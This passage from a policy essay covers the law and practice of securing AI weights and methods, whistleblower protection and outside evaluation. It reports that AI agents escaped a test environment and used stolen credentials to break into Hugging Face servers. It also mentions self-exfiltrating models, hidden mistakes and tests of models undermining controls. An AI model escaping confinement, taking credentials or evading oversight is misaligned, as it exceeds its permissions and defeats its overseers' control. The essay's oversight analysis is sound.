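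Secrecy would also exclude many of the people who do the research. Rozenshtein warns that even an export control on weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worry the government, and requiring security clearances would exclude more people. Congress loosened the nuclear rules in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors. AI already has a huge private industry, so strict rules would do more damage from the start.

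A narrower law would be easier to defend. A ban on publishing working instructions for a biological weapon would resemble the restraint in the *Progressive* case much more closely than a ban on publishing a faster way to train models. The narrower law would leave owners to protect their own training methods, but leading developers already have strong reasons not to publish those.

### Duties to keep AI assets secure

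A few newer rules require security measures in advance, so a developer may be at fault before anyone steals anything.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US export threshold. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, each signatory sets a security goal that covers outside criminals, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The code's detailed measures concentrate on unreleased weights and include a register of every place where they are stored, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews. The code also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider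 threat.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. The law still binds Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The word "adequate" is vague, and the code sets no general duty to compartmentalise training methods.

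California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little can comply fairly easily.

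SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about unauthorised access to model weights only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy who copied a model and harmed nobody. The EU code is stricter, since signatories agree to report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people to notice that a company is not following its own framework.

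NIST names the widest range of assets. Its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely covers weights, source code, training and test data, training pipelines and reward models (which score answers during training). In August 2025 it proposed adapting the government's catalogue of security controls to AI, with one set of controls for developers. Companies don't have to follow this guidance unless a contract or another rule requires it, but a court might use it to judge whether their security measures were reasonable.

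The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that it includes independent audits and protection against unintended access to systems. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

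The published list of deadlines does not mention weights or any other kind of information, and it gives no date by which the auditors must finish. Much therefore depends on what the companies put in their standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

Laws that focus on models can easily miss other sensitive information that a developer holds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues for regulating the developer's activities as a whole, since rules about a model's properties don't cover, for example, how the developer handles new algorithmic secrets. Sherman warns that inconsistent definitions of "AI data" could make it harder for countries to work together. A broader duty on developers would fill some of the gaps below, but it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can't count the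 people who have heard an idea the way they can count copies of a weight file.

The table shows how the main legal tools applied in early December 2026. It leaves out hacking laws, which make most break-ins a crime whatever the intruder takes.

| Kind of information | Trade secret law | US export controls | US government secrecy | Duty to secure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the developer guards them | General limits and letters to single companies; no category of their own since the repeal | Only for government work, or perhaps if they reveal nuclear secrets | EU and California |
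| Training methods and design know-how | Yes, but not against rediscovery | General limits only | Only for government work or after a patent application | None that names them; NIST advice covers code |
| Answers and reasoning traces | Hidden traces probably; ordinary answers doubtful | Some technical content; remote access disputed | Nuclear weapons information | None that names them |
| Training data and graded tasks | Yes, if unpublished | Only controlled technical content | Only for government work or nuclear content | NIST advice; privacy law for personal data |
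| Held-out test sets | Yes, if secrecy gives them commercial value | Only controlled technical content | Only for government work or nuclear content | NIST advice |
| User conversations | Only business secrets in them | Only controlled technical content | Only government secrets or nuclear content in them | Privacy law, which in Europe can also apply to weights |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Only if secrecy gives them commercial value | Only controlled technical content | Government tests and nuclear content | None that names them |
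| Discoveries made by models | Until publication, but not against rediscovery | Only controlled technical content | Government work, nuclear content or a patent application | None that names them |

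## Who must still be told, and what does secrecy cost?

Several groups have good reason to see some of what a security team would keep secret. Regulators cannot enforce a rule about powerful models without knowing which models are powerful. Outside evaluators are useful because a developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Safety researchers at other companies could avoid a failure that someone has already found if they were told about it. Customers need to know how a model can go wrong before they give it their files, and employees who see a danger need somebody they are allowed to tell. The public bears much of the risk but usually has no contract that entitles it to answers.

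These groups need different levels of detail. A hospital choosing an AI assistant should know that text hidden in an email could make the assistant leak patient records, but only an evaluator needs the exact text that causes the leak.

Even members of Congress can struggle to get answers from AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) said both companies provided some, but less than the members had requested. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. The company had instead pointed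 him to a conference presentation, a blog post, and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had not disclosed incidents in which its agents may have used other websites to coordinate.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, since an agent's log can contain training methods and passwords. But an inspector could have read them at OpenAI's offices, or the company could have shared them with the sensitive parts removed.

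### What could a developer share before training?

In 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to be open about how they did so, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share further details with trusted parties, such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists eight items they could share and argues that this would take little extra work because the companies already have the information.

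Belfield considers only two audiences, the public and trusted parties. For most items, he leaves open how to weigh commercial harm against public benefit. The table shows one way to divide each item. Its last column goes beyond his paper by listing related details that a developer could reasonably keep private.

| Item | Public | Trusted parties only | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of training | The expected quarter | Exact start and end | The schedule of research experiments |
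| Computing used | Whether the run will pass a legal threshold | The expected number of operations | Techniques that reduce the computing needed |
| Training data | Broad types, including any biological sequences | Main sources, and steps against poisoning | The exact mix and filters |
| Expected abilities and risks | Which risk thresholds the model may reach | The forecast and the reasons for it | Unpublished methods behind the forecast |
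| Monitoring during training | What the developer measures, and when it would stop | Details of the tests, and known gaps | Detection rules that an attacker could learn to evade |
| Data centres | Owner, energy source and rough size | Which site will train the model | Network plans |
| Security measures | Whether they meet the developer's commitments | The security level and main controls | Keys and unrepaired weaknesses |
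| Evaluators | Who they are, and what time and resources they have | Their detailed terms of access | Held-out questions and dangerous answers |

Belfield points out that a government could check several of these items against each other. Suppose a developer reports that it will use 100,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

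If the developer declared only 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, a regulator could ask what the chips were doing for the other six-sevenths of the time.

Training dates are commercially sensitive because a competitor could use them to time its own release. The location of a data centre is probably less secret than it seems. Belfield notes that a site drawing a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellite images often reveal its energy source. He sees little reason to hide the evaluators' names, since developers usually publish them after training.

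### Three dismissals at OpenAI

It is not always clear what an employee may tell a trusted party. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

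OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what they had done. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave three different accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

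Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

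Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But Korbak's job involved discussing an internal incident with an outside organisation, so he could not have worked out what was allowed from an ordinary rule against discussing company business. He would have needed a written list of what METR could see, someone to approve exceptions, and an agreed channel. The company would also have had to decide how long to keep messages, because disappearing messages protect a conversation from someone who steals the phone but also prevent an investigator from checking what was said.

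OpenAI had reason to worry about insiders. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But if a company treats an auditor's contact much like a suspected spy, employees may not want to take on that role. The researchers wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or narrow METR's work. OpenAI did give METR further access in November, within limits.

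OpenAI had been through a similar dispute before. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for an alleged leak. He said the leak was a planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive.

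### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws generally protect certain disclosures to certain recipients, and private evaluators are seldom among them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove this protection. Under another rule, companies may not stop people from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had been too restrictive (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024).

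California's SB 53 also covers reports of some dangers that don't involve breaking the law. It protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

Suppose that an engineer finds a copy of the weights on an unencrypted server:

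- If she tells a state official, her protection may depend on what the company has promised. If its published SB 53 framework promises encryption, she can report a suspected violation of law.
- If she tells METR without permission, these laws probably do not protect her.
- If she tells a newspaper, they probably do not protect her either, and the article might help a thief.

As introduced in May 2025, a federal bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if those failures broke no law.

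In 2024, current and former AI company employees signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, support open discussion, and not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The last request is hard for a security team to accept because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

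The other routes sometimes fail, and a protected channel achieves little if the people who receive the warning also set the release deadline. Constantin reports, citing a letter from twenty House Democrats, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

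### How can outsiders check a claim without taking a copy?

A developer can let outsiders examine sensitive material on its own premises. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four outside groups work in a secure environment at the company, under agreed rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what Apollo could not examine.

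OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, which Altman made after Anthropic pledged the same. Wider access would help evaluators find problems that nobody thought to show them, but it would also create more insiders for a spy to recruit. Even employee-level access could leave large gaps in a company that strictly limits what each employee can see.

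Redacted reports, which leave out dangerous or commercially sensitive material, are easier to produce, but readers cannot tell whether the developer removed a paragraph to protect the public or its own reputation. An outside reviewer who has seen more of the material can help them judge. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, with access to information that Anthropic did not publish.

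Cryptography could reduce the need to trust either the developer or a reviewer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a model test, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
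2. The evaluator sends a question, and the model answers.
3. The developer's software produces a proof that the weights with that fingerprint gave that answer.
4. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

In 2024, researchers reported that a system called zkLLM could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At one proof per question, a 500-question test would take about five days, and frontier models are much larger. The proof also shows only which weights produced an answer, not whether the questions were good or whether the developer has a more dangerous, undisclosed model.

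| Method | Use so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised review on the developer's premises | OpenAI's pilot, announced in November 2026 | Evaluators may not see what lies outside the agreed scope |
| Redacted report | Common | Readers cannot judge what is missing |
| Report or summary checked by a third party | METR's review for Anthropic; similar work by other evaluators | The reviewer depends on the developer for access |
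| Cryptographic proof about a model's answers | Mostly research | Slow for large models, and proves only a narrow claim |

### What secrecy costs

Strict compartments slow research within a company, and secrecy between companies makes them repeat one another's safety work. Suppose five developers each spend four researcher-years discovering that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. If the first had published its finding, the other four could have saved up to 16 researcher-years, and their users might have avoided the faulty models. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch an error, but teams that do not know about each other's work cannot compare results.

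Companies can also use security as an excuse to avoid embarrassment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. Miles Brundage said constraints on publishing were one reason he left OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. WIRED, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, according to Windows Central. These accounts all concern one company and come from critics and unnamed sources, but none describes material that would help someone steal a model.

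In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Brundage also argued that companies cut corners partly because outsiders struggle to verify how safe they are. A developer that spends heavily on safety may get little credit if customers cannot tell it from one that only claims to.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. People who know what the strongest models can do have more time to prepare, invest or lobby than everyone else. In December 2026, the US government and a few companies knew which encryption had become weak, while most organisations that relied on it had to guess. The problem would get worse if a developer used its best model only for its own research, because outsiders could not test it as customers.

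Governments have long kept too much secret. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read did not need to be secret. His commission found that agencies had failed to share information that could have helped them understand the plot. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of harm to national security from their publication. In 2017 the US classification system cost more than $18 billion.

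Officials overclassify largely because releasing a real secret can end a career, while classifying a harmless document seldom has any consequences. AI company staff have similar incentives, and the October dismissals probably strengthened them. Agents could make overclassification worse through the labels their work inherits.

The US executive order on classification is meant to prevent this. It forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or when they significantly doubt the need to classify it. It also lets employees with authorised access challenge a label. A developer could adopt the same rules, but they have not stopped overclassification in government. Automatic expiry dates might help more, with exceptions for material such as instructions for making weapons.

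### The case for open weights, and the reply

Some people would go much further than supervised access and publish the weights, ideally with the data and methods. They can point out that much of what outsiders know about training comes from open projects such as Olmo. Luo and colleagues' study of memorised personal details, for instance, depended on a public training set. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings without asking its developer for permission or worrying about losing access.

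Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies and governments. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to turn it off for every customer. A hospital running an open model on its own computers could have kept using it, and would not have had to send its patients' conversations to an outside host.

Security specialists also argue for openness because it lets experts look for flaws in a system before people depend on it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher that meets this standard doesn't depend on a secret design, so its designers can publish it for others to check. Anthropic could find the weakness in HAWK before anyone used the scheme because its designers had published it.

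Secrecy may also exclude the wrong people. If a leading state can steal a model's weights anyway, and rivals can build something similar within months, secrecy mainly keeps the model from honest researchers and small companies, who would have found its faults and built defences against its misuse.

The reply is that Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, which protect information, while a powerful model can also be used to break such protections. Publishing a cipher's design lets its designers fix weaknesses before it is used. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, or stop people from removing its refusals. A model that finds flaws in nearly all software would help defenders, but attackers could use their own copies while maintainers were still fixing those flaws.

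A state that steals weights also has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas publication makes them available to any criminal or hobbyist who can rent enough computing power. Even if weight security fails against the most capable states (RAND's OC5), it may still stop the many less capable attackers in OC1 and OC2.

Withholding the Apertus weights would have prevented little harm, because the models' weapon recipes were not new. For a stronger model, the developer could publish its safety findings and less sensitive methods immediately, but release the weights only after defenders had repaired the flaws the model could find. That delay would lose most of its value if another developer released an equally capable open model first.
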